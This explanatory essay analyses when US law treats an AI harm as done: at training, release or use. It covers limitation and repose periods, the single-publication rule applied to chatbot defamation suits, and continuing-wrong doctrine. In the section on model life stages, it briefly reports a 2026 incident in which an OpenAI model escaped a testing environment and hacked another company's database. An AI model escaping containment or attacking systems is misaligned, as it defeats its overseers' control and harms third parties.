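# AI liability at training, release or use: when the law treats the harmful act as done

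## Why the law needs a date for an AI harm

AI liability law determines who pays when an artificial intelligence system injures someone, costs them money or violates their rights. In the United States it is mostly tort law, the rules on wrongful injury that state judges built up case by case. Statutes on copyright, privacy, employment and safety add further claims. These rules developed around events with an obvious date, such as a car crash, a newspaper edition or the sale of a ladder. An AI model has no such single date, because its developer trains it once, releases it once or in a few versions, and then runs it millions of times. If one of those runs ends in harm, a court has to decide which event counts as the wrongful act. The *attachment point* is the stage (training, release or individual use) where the law places that act or the duty to avoid it.

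Courts have ruled in only a few AI cases on when the harmful act took place. They have long ruled on older versions of this question, and much of what anyone can now say about AI is inferred from those rulings.

### The stages of a model's life

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but nobody writes the vast array of numbers, called weights, that makes up the inside of a modern AI model. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how developers arrive at those numbers. They first collect an enormous body of text, largely from the internet and increasingly from the output of other models. They then pre-train the model, whose weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with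 the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After a very large number of rounds, the model predicts the next fragment of text well but can do nothing else.

Fine-tuning turns that predictor into something people can use. Human annotators or other AI systems write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, or score its answers so that further training favours the higher-scoring ones. Developers also do much of their safety work at this stage, suppressing unwanted behaviour such as giving advice on making weapons. "Training" covers everything from data collection to the last round of fine-tuning.

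An AI model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. Developers use new models internally to write code, test other models and speed up AI research. In July 2026, as Ramakrishnan recounts, an OpenAI model escaped from a testing environment and carried out a hacking operation against another company's online database. If the law treated every AI wrong as happening at release, that company would have no date on which to base a claim.

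Release makes a model available outside the developer, and the form it takes matters a great deal for liability. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and give users access through a website or programming interface, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a user or alter the model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as what is called an open-weight model. They cannot monitor or correct the downloaded copies, and a user with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away. Some developers release in steps, giving selected groups access first.

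A hosted model usually changes after release. An update may replace the weights or change only what surrounds them, such as the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. The last stage is inference, one run of the model on one input, and it is the only stage ordinary people see.

### The parts of a tort claim

Negligence, meaning carelessness that injures someone, is in Ramakrishnan's view the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. No state court, Ramakrishnan notes, has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product, which would bring in stricter rules. Almost every US state divides negligence into four elements, as Goldberg and Zipursky found in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (2001). The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), explains them with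 everyday cases:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the victim some level of care. Motorists owe pedestrians reasonable care.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of it, say by looking at a phone while driving.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough. A defendant usually answers only for harm that it could reasonably have anticipated.
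- **Injury.** The victim suffered a harm that the law recognises. Courts accept bodily harm and property damage readily and are warier of purely financial loss.

A distracted driver's breach and the injury it causes come within a second of each other. An AI developer's breach may come years before the injury, because the developer can be careless at several stages. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a developer may be negligent in developing a system, storing it or releasing it. A company that skips its tests for dangerous medical advice in 2024 is careless in 2024. If nobody acts on such advice until 2026, injury, the fourth element of negligence, is missing until then, and no one has a claim to bring.

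### Accrual, limitation, discovery and repose

A claim *accrues* when the victim could first go to court and win something. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the California Supreme Court said that a claim traditionally accrues when the last of its essential elements (wrongdoing, harm and causation) occurs. In a case in the same court over tax returns an accountant had filed negligently, the deadline for suing depended on when the client suffered "actual injury", which may come well after the return is filed.

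The *limitation period* is the time a person has to sue after a claim accrues. North Carolina allows three years for personal injury or property damage. A *discovery rule* delays accrual until the victim knew of the wrong, or would have known of it with reasonable care. A *statute of repose* sets a deadline that runs from the defendant's act, even if the victim has not yet been harmed or does not know of the wrong.

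The date of a defendant's act can decide whether a claim survives. CTS Corporation ran an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, and sold the site in 1987 with a promise that it was environmentally sound. In 2009 people living there learned from the federal Environmental Protection Agency that chemicals had contaminated their well water, and in 2011 they sued. They met the three-year limitation period, which began only when the damage became apparent. But North Carolina also had a statute of repose that ended all liability ten years after the defendant's last culpable act. That period ran out in 1997, twelve years before the residents knew of the contamination. They argued that a federal pollution statute overrode the cut-off, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *CTS Corporation v. Waldburger* (2014) that Congress had displaced only state limitation periods, not statutes of repose.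 North Carolina has since exempted groundwater contamination suits from its repose statute (Barclay 2015).

The Court distinguished limitation periods from statutes of repose by their purpose. Limitation periods push victims to sue promptly, so a judge can pause the clock for someone who was diligent but met an extraordinary obstacle. A statute of repose reflects a legislature's decision that a defendant should eventually be free from liability, and judges generally cannot pause it. Some laws contain both. The securities statute in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. ANZ Securities* (2017) gave investors a one-year limitation period within an absolute limit of three years from the offering. Repose can even bar a claim before the injury happens. Downey Brand, a law firm, gives the example of California's ten-year rule for hidden construction defects, under which a person first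 injured by a defect in the eleventh year cannot sue.

### One injury and four possible clocks

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model in March 2024, releases it on its own servers in September 2024 and updates it in June 2025. In October 2026 a user follows the model's advice and is physically injured. The user sues the developer in August 2028, in a state that allows two years to bring a tort suit. The Alaska statute at issue in *Van Horn Lodge, Inc. v. White* set the same limit.

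| Clock starts at | Two years end in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, March 2024 | March 2026 | Expires seven months before the injury |
| Release, September 2024 | September 2026 | Expires one month before the injury |
| Update, June 2025 | June 2027 | Expires fourteen months before the suit |
| Injury, October 2026 | October 2028 | Suit is in time, with two months to spare |

If the two-year limitation period started at training or release, the user would lose the right to sue before being injured. If it started at the update, the user would have eight months after the injury, and a badly hurt person might spend much of that time in treatment. The suit is in time only if the period starts at the injury. A discovery rule could extend the deadline further. If the user first had reason to connect the injury with the model's advice in January 2027, the two years would end in January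 2029.

Ordinary injury law starts the limitation period at the injury. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this traditional rule in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), in which a merchant challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve regulation that first injured it in 2018. The Federal Reserve Board argued that the six years for challenging the regulation had begun when the regulation became final. The majority held that a claim accrues when the plaintiff has a "complete and present cause of action", which the merchant did not have until the regulation injured it. According to the American Constitution Society (2024), Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the meaning of "accrues" depends on context, and that in suits against agencies the time had long been counted from the agency's action. The case interprets a federal statute and does not bind a state court hearing a tort suit, but *Aryeh*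 states much the same rule for California.

The developer in the hypothetical case would therefore gain little by pointing out that it finished training in March 2024. The user's claim did not exist until October 2026, whichever earlier act was careless. In an ordinary injury suit, the point at which liability attaches has little effect on the limitation period.

### Where the choice still matters

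Whether the law treats training, release or use as the harmful act directly affects the limitation period when a violation needs no injury. Copyright owners can sue over the copying itself, so it mattered in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the complaints alleged infringement at both a training stage and an output stage. Safety statutes can work the same way. Suppose a law forbids releasing a model without a particular test and allows two years for enforcement. If a developer releases an untested model in September 2024, time runs out in September 2026, even if the model is still answering questions. If the law instead forbids each use of an untested model, every answer starts a new two-year period.

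Repose raises the same difficulty for people who are actually injured. A ten-year repose period like North Carolina's runs from the defendant's last act "giving rise to the cause of action". If the user in the invented case were injured in March 2035 and sued in April 2035, the claim would depend on which act that was. If it was the release, the deadline passed in September 2034 and the user has no claim. If it was the June 2025 update, the user sued two months before the deadline. If a hosted model's own answer counts as the developer's act, the period has barely begun. No general definition of repose settles which of these is right, so a court would have to decide what the developer did that gave rise to the claim.

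The point at which liability attaches also determines the number of claims. Libel law's single-publication rule allows only one claim for a whole print run. Elsewhere, the number of claims can greatly increase the damages. Ramakrishnan lists a 2026 Florida bill that proposed letting minors and their guardians sue operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. If a child has 300 harmful conversations with a chatbot and the violation is making it available to that child, the family can recover at most $10,000. If each conversation is a violation, the maximum is $3 million.

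A court also needs a date at which to judge the developer's care. Negligence depends on what the defendant could reasonably have anticipated, and developers learn about their models quickly. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that point. Ramakrishnan adds that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities, including harmful ones, may become evident only after release. In the invented case, a jury judging the developer's care as of September 2024 will ask what testing a careful developer would have done before launch. If the date is October 2026, the jury can also consider two years of complaints, user logs and published research, and ask why the developer left the model as it was. Product liability,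 where it applies, depends on the product's condition when it was sold, which favours the earlier date.

Finally, the choice of date affects who can be sued. Training is the developer's act, and release usually is too, but an update or a use may be someone else's. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a copy of its model's weights to a university. The university carelessly fine-tunes them into a diagnostic tool for rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan argues that the university may properly be liable but that the developer should not be, unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. The person running a downloaded model may have no connection to anyone who built it, and an update on the developer's servers doesn't change copies already on other people's machines. Under a 2025 California statute, a defendant cannot escape civil liability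 by shifting the blame to the AI and arguing that it acted autonomously.

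## One publication, one claim: the single-publication rule and AI output

Libel law faced the problem of one release and many uses long before software. A newspaper may print thousands of copies of an article and keep back copies that someone reads decades later. Libel is the written form of defamation, the tort of harming a person's reputation with a false statement. The victim can sue only if somebody else receives the statement, which lawyers call *publication*. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US tort law, telling one person other than the victim is enough. Taken literally, this means a newspaper that prints a libelous article for ten thousand readers publishes ten thousand libels, and another whenever it sells an old copy.

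### From the Duke of Brunswick to one claim per edition

English judges once accepted that consequence. In 1830 the *Weekly Dispatch* printed an article attacking the Duke of Brunswick. Seventeen years later, long after the six-year limit for suing had passed, the Duke sent a servant to the newspaper's office to buy a back copy, and sued over the sale. In *Duke of Brunswick v. Harmer* (1849) the court held that handing the copy to the servant was a fresh publication with its own limitation period. American courts inherited the approach. *The Duty to Correct Your Own Libelous Posts*, Eugene Volokh's post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the first Restatement, from 1938, under which a victim had ten claims if ten people bought the newspaper.

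New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, abandoned that rule for books in *Gregoire v. Putnam's Sons* (1948). A publisher had sold a copy of a libellous book from its stock years after the book came out. The judges reasoned that if that sale counted as a new publication, the time for suing would not run out while a copy remained in the warehouse, which would defeat the legislature's deadline. They held that one edition is one publication, and that time runs from the day it first appears. The Uniform Single Publication Act, a model text for state legislatures, extended the idea, and seven states adopted it, including California, Illinois and Pennsylvania.

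Section 577A of the second Restatement starts from the old rule that several communications by the same person are normally separate publications. It makes an exception for any one edition of a book or newspaper, any one broadcast, and any "similar aggregate communication". For these the victim can bring only one suit, can recover in it for the damage suffered in every state, and cannot sue again after a judgment. The section does not say when the limitations period begins. As Volokh points out, courts settled that themselves, reasoning that a single publication must start a single limitations period on the day of first distribution.

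England kept the Duke of Brunswick's rule until section 8 of the Defamation Act 2013 came into force. The English single-publication rule affects only the time limit for suing. If someone publishes a statement to the public and later publishes substantially the same statement, the one-year period for the later publication runs from the date of the first. The rule does not apply if the manner of the later publication is materially different, and in deciding this a judge may consider how prominent it was and how widely it spread. Courts can also still allow a late claim to proceed.

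### Firth v. State of New York

George Firth ran the law enforcement division of New York's Department of Environmental Conservation and was responsible for buying its weapons. On December 16, 1996, the State Inspector General issued a report, "The Best Bang for Their Buck", that criticised his management and his purchases. The State Education Department put a summary on its website the same day, with links to the full text. Firth filed his claim on March 18, 1998. New York allows one year to sue for defamation, so he was three months late unless something had restarted that period.

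In *Firth v. State of NY* (2002), Firth argued that every "hit" on the page was a new publication. He thought the single-publication rule was made for newsstands and did not fit websites, because an owner can alter a site at any time and people see a web page only if they request it. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed. It saw a public website as mass media on a much larger scale, which made the reasons behind *Gregoire* stronger. Millions of people might open a page over an indefinite time. If each visit restarted the limitation period, publishers would face endless lawsuits and people would hesitate to put information online. The court thought the rule also helped victims, because they could collect all their damages in one case.

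Firth also argued that the Education Department republished the report about him in May 1997, when it added another Inspector General's report, about the Department of Motor Vehicles, to the same website. That would have put his suit in time by about two months. The court rejected this argument too, because nobody could infer that the State had added an unrelated document to bring the older one to new readers. The opposite rule would force publishers either to stop updating their sites or to open a separate site for each new item. The judges mentioned that their own court's website grew with every batch of decisions.

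### What restarts the clock

A publisher restarts the limitations period by issuing the statement again on a separate occasion, in a form that is meant to reach a new audience and does. A paperback that follows the hardback restarts it, as does an afternoon edition that follows the morning paper. Later sales from the original stock, which New York courts call delayed circulation, do not restart it.

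Trial judges have had to apply this to websites. *Martin v Daily News, L.P* (2012) was decided by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. The plaintiff, Martin, was himself a judge and sued over a 2007 newspaper column. The column had dropped off the paper's website during a change of software. In 2010 the paper's lawyers had it restored because they feared that its absence might look like an admission. An editor pasted the text into a new template, which added buttons for sharing on Facebook and Twitter. Martin's lawyer used the Facebook button to send the column to 107 friends. The court found no republication because the paper was addressing the same audience as before, the visitors to its website, and had made only minor changes to the text. It attributed any further spread to readers, not the publisher.

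Even a text that people see only on request can be a single publication. In *Rare 1 Corp v Moshe Zwiebel Diamond Corp* (2006), jewellers who subscribed to an online trade service could post comments about one another's businesses for other members to look up. A dealer sued in January 2006 over a comment from May 2002 and compared each lookup to issuing a false credit report. The New York Supreme Court judge thought a lookup was more like turning to a page in a book. The credit report comparison would not have helped the dealer anyway, because New York courts had held that sending out "qualitatively identical" reports again was not republication.

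The cases are less clear about whether moving a text restarts the limitation period. The judge in the jewellers' case read a 2003 appeal ruling in Firth's litigation as holding that transferring a text to a second website does. The judge in Martin's case read the same ruling more narrowly. In Firth's case, he had alleged that the State moved the report to a new directory on the same site, and the allegation survived because the State had produced no witness to explain what had happened.

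### Release day or the day of the answer

None of the AI rulings described below applies the single-publication rule to a language model, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from print and web cases.

A developer would argue first that it made one decision, to release a model, and that the answers then came automatically, much as the State's web server sent the report to anyone who asked. Separate claims would also multiply quickly. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false accusations in the output of its AI products. According to the Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), he alleges that the AI itself gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. If each answer is a publication, that figure implies up to 2.8 million claims, with new ones arising for as long as the service runs. Developers also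 retire old versions and may delete logs, and the same question can draw a different answer each time, so a court hearing the case years later might be unable to find out what users saw.

However, on the day a model is released there is nothing yet to sue over. Firth could have read every word about himself on December 16, 1996, but a model's false sentence about a particular person does not exist, and injures no one, until somebody's question produces it. As in an ordinary injury case, a time limit that ran from release could expire before anyone had read the falsehood. Libel plaintiffs must also show fault, and Volokh thinks it highly unlikely that a company will know at the design stage that its program will produce falsehoods about particular people. A claim tied to release would therefore usually fail even if the victim sued immediately.

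The wording of section 577A also supports treating each answer as a separate publication, since an answer composed for one person is hard to describe as an edition or an aggregate communication. Volokh notes that the drafters called their exception an exceptional rule for cases in which two or more people hear the same communication at the same time, and he doubts that they had even web pages in mind. In *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025), Rosalind English reads the Restatement as making each response to a prompt a publication. This seems the better reading for freshly written answers.

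The credit-report cases give developers some support. They suggest a compromise in which each distinct falsehood is one publication, dated from the first answer that contained it. English law already has a suitable test, "substantially the same", but a private answer to one user may not be a publication "to the public", in which case section 8 would never start the clock. Grouping the answers would also be a lot of work. Starbuck is suing over 22 of them. Four falsely place him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and are easy to group. Others accuse him of misconduct toward "multiple women", toward at least eight women, or toward a minor, and it is unclear whether those are one falsehood or three. Victims usually can't find out when a hosted model first produced a claim, so the compromise would be harsh without a discovery rule.

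### Four ways an answer reaches a reader

A private answer in a chat window is the plainest case for separate claims. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, Volokh argues that one-to-one output counts as published, since defamation law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls. The limitations period would start when the user reads the answer. If the only reader is the person defamed, there is no publication, so people who test a chatbot by asking about themselves would have no publication to sue over. Some lawyers doubt that the company is the publisher. The law firm Benesch asks whether an answer produced only because a user typed a question comes from the platform, the user or no one.

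Some chatbots let a user turn a conversation into a web page and share the link. Everyone who opens the page then sees the same fixed text, which is almost exactly the situation in Firth. By that reasoning, the page is one publication, dated from the day the link goes live, however many people click on it. The user who created the link is the most likely publisher of the page. The developer published the original answer to the user, but could use the reasoning from Martin's case to argue that the later spread was a reader's act. A user who asks the question again and shares the new answer has made a new text, and probably a new publication.

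AI summaries above search results fall between the two. If a search company generates a summary once, stores it and shows that copy to everyone who types the same words, the summary is close to a newspaper paragraph, and a single limitation period running from first display seems right. Refreshed summaries are harder to classify. A new version that repeats the falsehood in slightly different words, for the same stream of searchers, resembles the restored newspaper column and might not restart the period. A version that adds a new accusation should start a new one. If the company stores nothing and writes a new summary for each search, the summaries are private answers again, even though searchers see the same box on the same page, so the outcome could depend on an engineering choice that no outsider can observe.

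Downloadable weights fit libel law worst. The developer only uploads a file of numbers, which nobody can read as a statement about anyone. Any false sentence appears later, on a machine that someone else controls. If the upload is the publication, the claim dates from before the libel exists. If each run is a publication, the publisher is presumably whoever operates the copy, such as a company that runs a chatbot on it, and not the developer. If the developer learns that its model produces a particular falsehood and then uploads a new version with the same defect, a plaintiff could call that a new edition, like the paperback, but would still have to answer the objection that the file contains no readable statement.

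### The suits so far

Judges have decided few AI defamation cases, and none of the rulings below fixes the day on which time starts to run.

The first reasoned US decision was *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The output named Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. He sued within weeks, and on May 19, 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone, a law firm, sets out three independent grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings in it and in OpenAI's terms. Walters had not proved negligence, let alone the *actual malice* that public figures must show, meaning knowledge that the statement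 was false or reckless disregard of whether it was. And he admitted that he had suffered no harm. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, adds in *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) that the judge rejected the argument that releasing software that can invent facts is fault in itself, which undercuts any libel claim based on the release alone.

A court can learn little about mass distribution from one reader who worked out the truth within about ninety minutes. In England, a claimant must prove serious harm to reputation, and Inforrm, a media law blog, points out that it is difficult to establish how many people received the falsehood when answers vary from user to user.

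Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, can point to a wider audience. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers explained that they had learned from Google searches of a state lawsuit over its sales practices, but the state had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Google had brought its AI summaries to US searchers in May 2024, so even a one-year clock running from the feature's launch would not have barred the claim. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. That ruling did not concern the deadline for filing suit.

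Other suits ended before a judge reached the question. An aerospace educator sued Microsoft after Bing's output merged him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name, and the court sent his claim to arbitration. Starbuck settled his earlier suit, against Meta, in August 2025.

Starbuck's case against Google has gone further. On July 24, 2026, the Delaware judge refused to dismiss it. Google had challenged publication, malice and damages, but accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling settles none of the larger questions. Google did not raise the limitation period, and the way Starbuck framed his claim may explain why. The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) describes falsehoods spreading for nearly two years, but he sues only on 22 answers dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, and he filed on October 22. If the court had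 dated his claim from February 2024, when Google merged its Bard chatbot into Gemini, a one-year limit like New York's would have expired eight months before he sued. He brought a single count of defamation, so the case also leaves open whether each answer gives rise to a separate claim.

A court in Munich has gone furthest against a developer. On May 28, 2026, it held Google directly responsible for the text of search summaries that wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, and issued a preliminary injunction, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The court gave no weight to Google's advice that users should check the answers, ASIS International reports, and Google said it would appeal. Because the injunction bars Google from repeating the claims in future answers, the court did not need to count the past ones.

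### Liability after notice

Volokh has proposed a rule that would make the date of release matter much less. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* considers a person who discovers that a chatbot's output contains invented quotations about a crime, and tells the company. The company then knows that its program is producing a falsehood. Without retraining the model, it can add a filter that checks each answer against a list of reported falsehoods before the user sees it. If it does nothing and the output continues, Volokh argues, it is acting with knowledge or recklessness, and even a public figure can sue. A company that takes reasonable steps is safe from a claim of knowing defamation, although some versions may slip through. He compares the company with a bookshop, which is liable for a libellous book once it knows,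 or has reason to know, what the book contains.

The main legal objection comes from print libel law. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel point out that courts typically measure fault at the time of publication, not afterwards. Volokh concedes that the few courts to consider the point for web pages have mostly agreed, holding that a publisher who honestly believed a story when posting it is not liable for leaving it up after learning the truth. *You Can't Unring the Bell*, an article written from the defence side, argues that a publisher with no duty to remove a statement cannot be negligent for failing to remove it. Volokh thinks these courts have stretched the single-publication rule beyond its purpose, which was to prevent multiple and stale lawsuits. He thinks that what a website owner knows after posting should count, because the owner can correct the page at any time. He would still usually start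 the limitation period at first posting.

For a chatbot, that dispute depends on the date of publication. If release is the only publication, a complaint always arrives too late to affect fault. If each answer is a publication, a complaint gives the company knowledge before it publishes the next answer, which is enough even on the strictest reading of the print cases. Starbuck's suit follows the second pattern. Google's legal department received his letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first answer he sues over came on August 14. The Delaware Superior Court accepted that the letters could be evidence of malice. Starbuck must still show what they contained and that they reached the people responsible for the output, because malice must exist in a person's mind, not just in a company's files.

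The practical objections apply whichever date a court picks. A filter will block some true statements about the complainant and miss some reworded false ones. Staff have to read the complaints, some of which will be dishonest. Volokh would limit the duty to inventions that a simple search exposes, such as quotations that appear in no source. Companies would not have to investigate real factual disputes, such as a credible newspaper report that its subject denies. He answers the objection about workload by comparing the company with a reporter, who must look into a denial before printing the story, even if such checks add up to a lot of work for the newspaper as a whole.

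Volokh also takes seriously the case for no liability at all. In *Large Libel Models* (2023), he accepts that suits could be costly, partly because lay judges and juries would have to decide which technical designs were feasible. In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, he describes what may be the strongest argument for immunity, that an AI answer is a useful first attempt at research which the user can then check, though Wolf River's former customers apparently did not.

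## Continuing wrongs: when an old decision is applied again

The single-publication rule covers one fixed text that reaches many readers. Courts have also faced decisions that someone makes once and then applies for years, such as a pay rate or a pass mark. An AI company does something similar when it trains a model and keeps running it. When courts treat the wrong as done depends on whether they see the later events as one long wrong, a series of separate wrongs, or only consequences of the original decision.

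### Three ways to count

In *Feltmeier v. Feltmeier* (2003), the Illinois Supreme Court considered Lynn Feltmeier's claim against her former husband, Robert, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that covers outrageous conduct causing severe distress. She alleged that he had beaten, threatened and isolated her throughout their eleven-year marriage and stalked her after the divorce. Illinois law gave her two years to sue, and she filed on August 25, 1999. Robert argued that each act had started its own two-year period, so she could not sue over anything he did before August 25, 1997. The court instead treated the alleged conduct as a *continuing tort*, a series of wrongful acts that make up one claim, with the two years running from the last act. Since she alleged acts as late as August 1999, her claim covered the whole marriage.

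The court reasoned that this tort is often cumulative. One insult may not be outrageous enough to sue over, and nobody can name the day on which the insults add up to a claim. It would be inconsistent to require a pattern of abuse and then start the limitation period at the first incident.

A year earlier, in *Belleville Toyota v. Toyota Motor Sales* (2002), the same court had refused to treat a decade of car deliveries that way. A dealer complained about the number of vehicles it had received under a computerised allocation system, which ran two to four times a month. The court held that each allocation was a separate violation of the state's franchise law and gave the dealer a new claim. Under this rule, called *separate accrual*, each violation has its own limitation period, so old claims expire while recent ones survive. Copyright law treats repeated infringements the same way.

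Chicago's construction of a subway tunnel under private land is an example of a past act with *lasting effects*. The owners argued that the city was trespassing for as long as the tunnel stayed there, but an Illinois appellate court held that their claim arose during construction. The tunnel's continued presence was an effect of the original trespass, and a single limitation period ran from that act.

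Suppose a company wrongs the same person on the first of every month from January 2020 to December 2025, and the person sues on June 15, 2026 under a two-year limit. If the court treats this as a continuing tort, the suit covers all 72 months. If each wrong has its own two-year limit (separate accrual), the suit covers the last 18. If the court decides that the company did one wrongful thing in January 2020 and the rest followed from it, the time to sue ran out in January 2022 and the person recovers nothing.

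A trained model resembles both the tunnel and the allocation system. Its weights stay the same until somebody changes them, but each run produces a new result for a particular person, as each allocation did for the dealer. The Illinois court called the allocations separate because each followed a discrete decision about the system's adjustable settings. A developer could therefore argue that it decided nothing after training. That argument would be weak for a company that hosts its model and keeps changing the filters and instructions around it, and stronger for one that leaves a system running untouched.

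The continuing tort rule could suit an AI product that harms one user gradually. A teenager might talk to a companion chatbot every night for a year, with no single conversation bad enough to support a claim. Under the reasoning in *Feltmeier*, the limitation period would start at the last harmful conversation. This inference is limited because Lynn Feltmeier had to allege that her husband intended to cause severe distress or knew that he probably would, and the Illinois court has declined to adopt the rule for torts in general. The rule also combines only acts against the same victim, so a user injured in 2026 cannot use it to link her claim to a stranger's injury in 2022.

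The same idea can delay the deadline set by a statute of repose. In *Cunningham v. Huffman* (1993), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the repose period for medical malpractice does not bar a patient who shows an unbroken course of negligent treatment. A person injured by a hosted model might compare years of service from one company to years of treatment by one doctor. But the court later explained that *Cunningham* rested on the wording of the malpractice statute, so the comparison would work only if the applicable law had similar wording.

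### Discrete acts, hostile workplaces and pay

US employment law has the most developed rules on old decisions that are applied again later, partly because its deadlines are so short. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before suing, a worker must file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) within 180 days of the unlawful practice, or 300 days in most states. A worker who complains about something that began years ago therefore has to identify an unlawful practice within that period.

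In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court divided these practices into two kinds. Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the railway company Amtrak, complained of particular decisions against him and of years of racial harassment. The justices agreed that a *discrete act*, such as firing or refusing to hire someone, starts its own filing period on the day it happens. A worker who misses that deadline cannot revive the claim by connecting it to a later act. By five votes to four, the justices treated a hostile work environment differently because it consists of many incidents that may not be unlawful individually. A worker who files within the deadline for one of those incidents can rely on them all. The reasoning is very close to that of *Feltmeier*.

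*Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007) was a harder case because an old decision affected every later pay cheque. Lilly Ledbetter was a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama, where managers set her salary in periodic reviews. By the end of 1997 she earned $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man in the same job earned $4,286. A jury found that Goodyear had discriminated against her because of her sex, but the Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four. The majority held that, because she alleged intentional discrimination, the intent had to accompany an act within the 180 days before her charge. In the majority's view, the acts were the decisions about her salary, and the later cheques only passed on their effects, as the tunnel had done in Illinois.

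Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that pay gaps grow in small steps and that workers often don't know what their colleagues earn, so a worker may have no reason to complain until the deadline has passed. Congress agreed, and under the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009 a violation occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory pay decision, when a person becomes subject to it, and each time the employer pays wages under it. The Act limits back pay to the two years before the charge. Lower courts have mostly confined the Act to pay, so the reasoning of the *Ledbetter* majority still matters for other intentional decisions.

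The majority also left an exception that could matter for AI. An employer that keeps a facially discriminatory pay structure commits a new violation each time it pays someone under it. If a developer deliberately built a model to give women lower scores, each later run would look more like an application of a discriminatory structure than a lingering effect of a past decision. Few developers would do that, however, and the more common complaint is that a model disadvantages a group without anyone intending it.

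### The Chicago firefighters' exam

*Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) dealt with unintended disadvantage. In July 1995 more than 26,000 people took a written exam for jobs in Chicago's fire department. In January 1996 the city announced that it would draw candidates at random from those who had scored 89 or more out of 100, whom it called "well qualified". It told those who had scored from 65 to 88, whom it called "qualified", that they would probably not hear from it but that it would keep their names on the list. The city made its first draw in May 1996, a second in October, and nine more over the next six years.

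More than 6,000 Black applicants who had scored in the "qualified" range and been passed over brought a *disparate impact* claim, which challenges a neutral-looking practice that harms one protected group more than others. They did not have to show that the city meant to discriminate. An employer can defend such a practice by proving that the job requires it. According to Proskauer's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the city conceded that the cut-off had a "severe disparate impact" on African Americans but argued that business necessity justified it. The trial court ruled for the applicants.

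Applicants had 300 days to file a charge, and the first to do so filed in March 1997, fourteen months after the city adopted the cut-off. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that sorting the scores was the only discriminatory act. On that view, the later draws followed automatically from the sorting, and the whole class had complained too late.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. The Congressional Research Service's *Timeliness of Disparate Impact Discrimination Claims Filed Under Title VII* (2010) summarises the holding as allowing such a claim each time an employer uses the results of a discriminatory test to hire. Justice Scalia's opinion starts from the text of Title VII, under which a plaintiff establishes a disparate impact claim by showing that an employer "uses" a particular employment practice that causes the impact. The city had used the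 cut-off whenever it drew names from the top group and passed over everyone else, even though it had made no new decision about the cut-off since January 1996.

The adoption of the cut-off could also have been challenged, as the law firm Seyfarth explains, but nobody filed a charge in time. The city argued that this made the cut-off lawful from then on. The Court accepted that nobody could now sue over the adoption. But it held, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains, that an applicant could still sue over a later application of the cut-off if they proved every element of the claim for that application.

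The city relied on *Ledbetter* and on older cases in which the Court had refused to treat the present effects of past acts as new violations. Scalia replied that the plaintiffs in those cases had alleged intentional discrimination, so they had to show an intentional act within the filing period. A disparate impact claim does not require intent, so an applicant need only show that the city used the practice within the period and that this use had a disparate impact.

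The city raised a serious practical objection that employers could be sued over tests they had used openly for years, after witnesses had left and evidence had disappeared. The Court acknowledged the problem but said the city's reading also led to a strange result, because an employer could keep using a test indefinitely, however many people it wrongly excluded, if nobody complained within 300 days of its adoption. The justices said it was not their task to choose the reading with the better consequences, and left any change to Congress.

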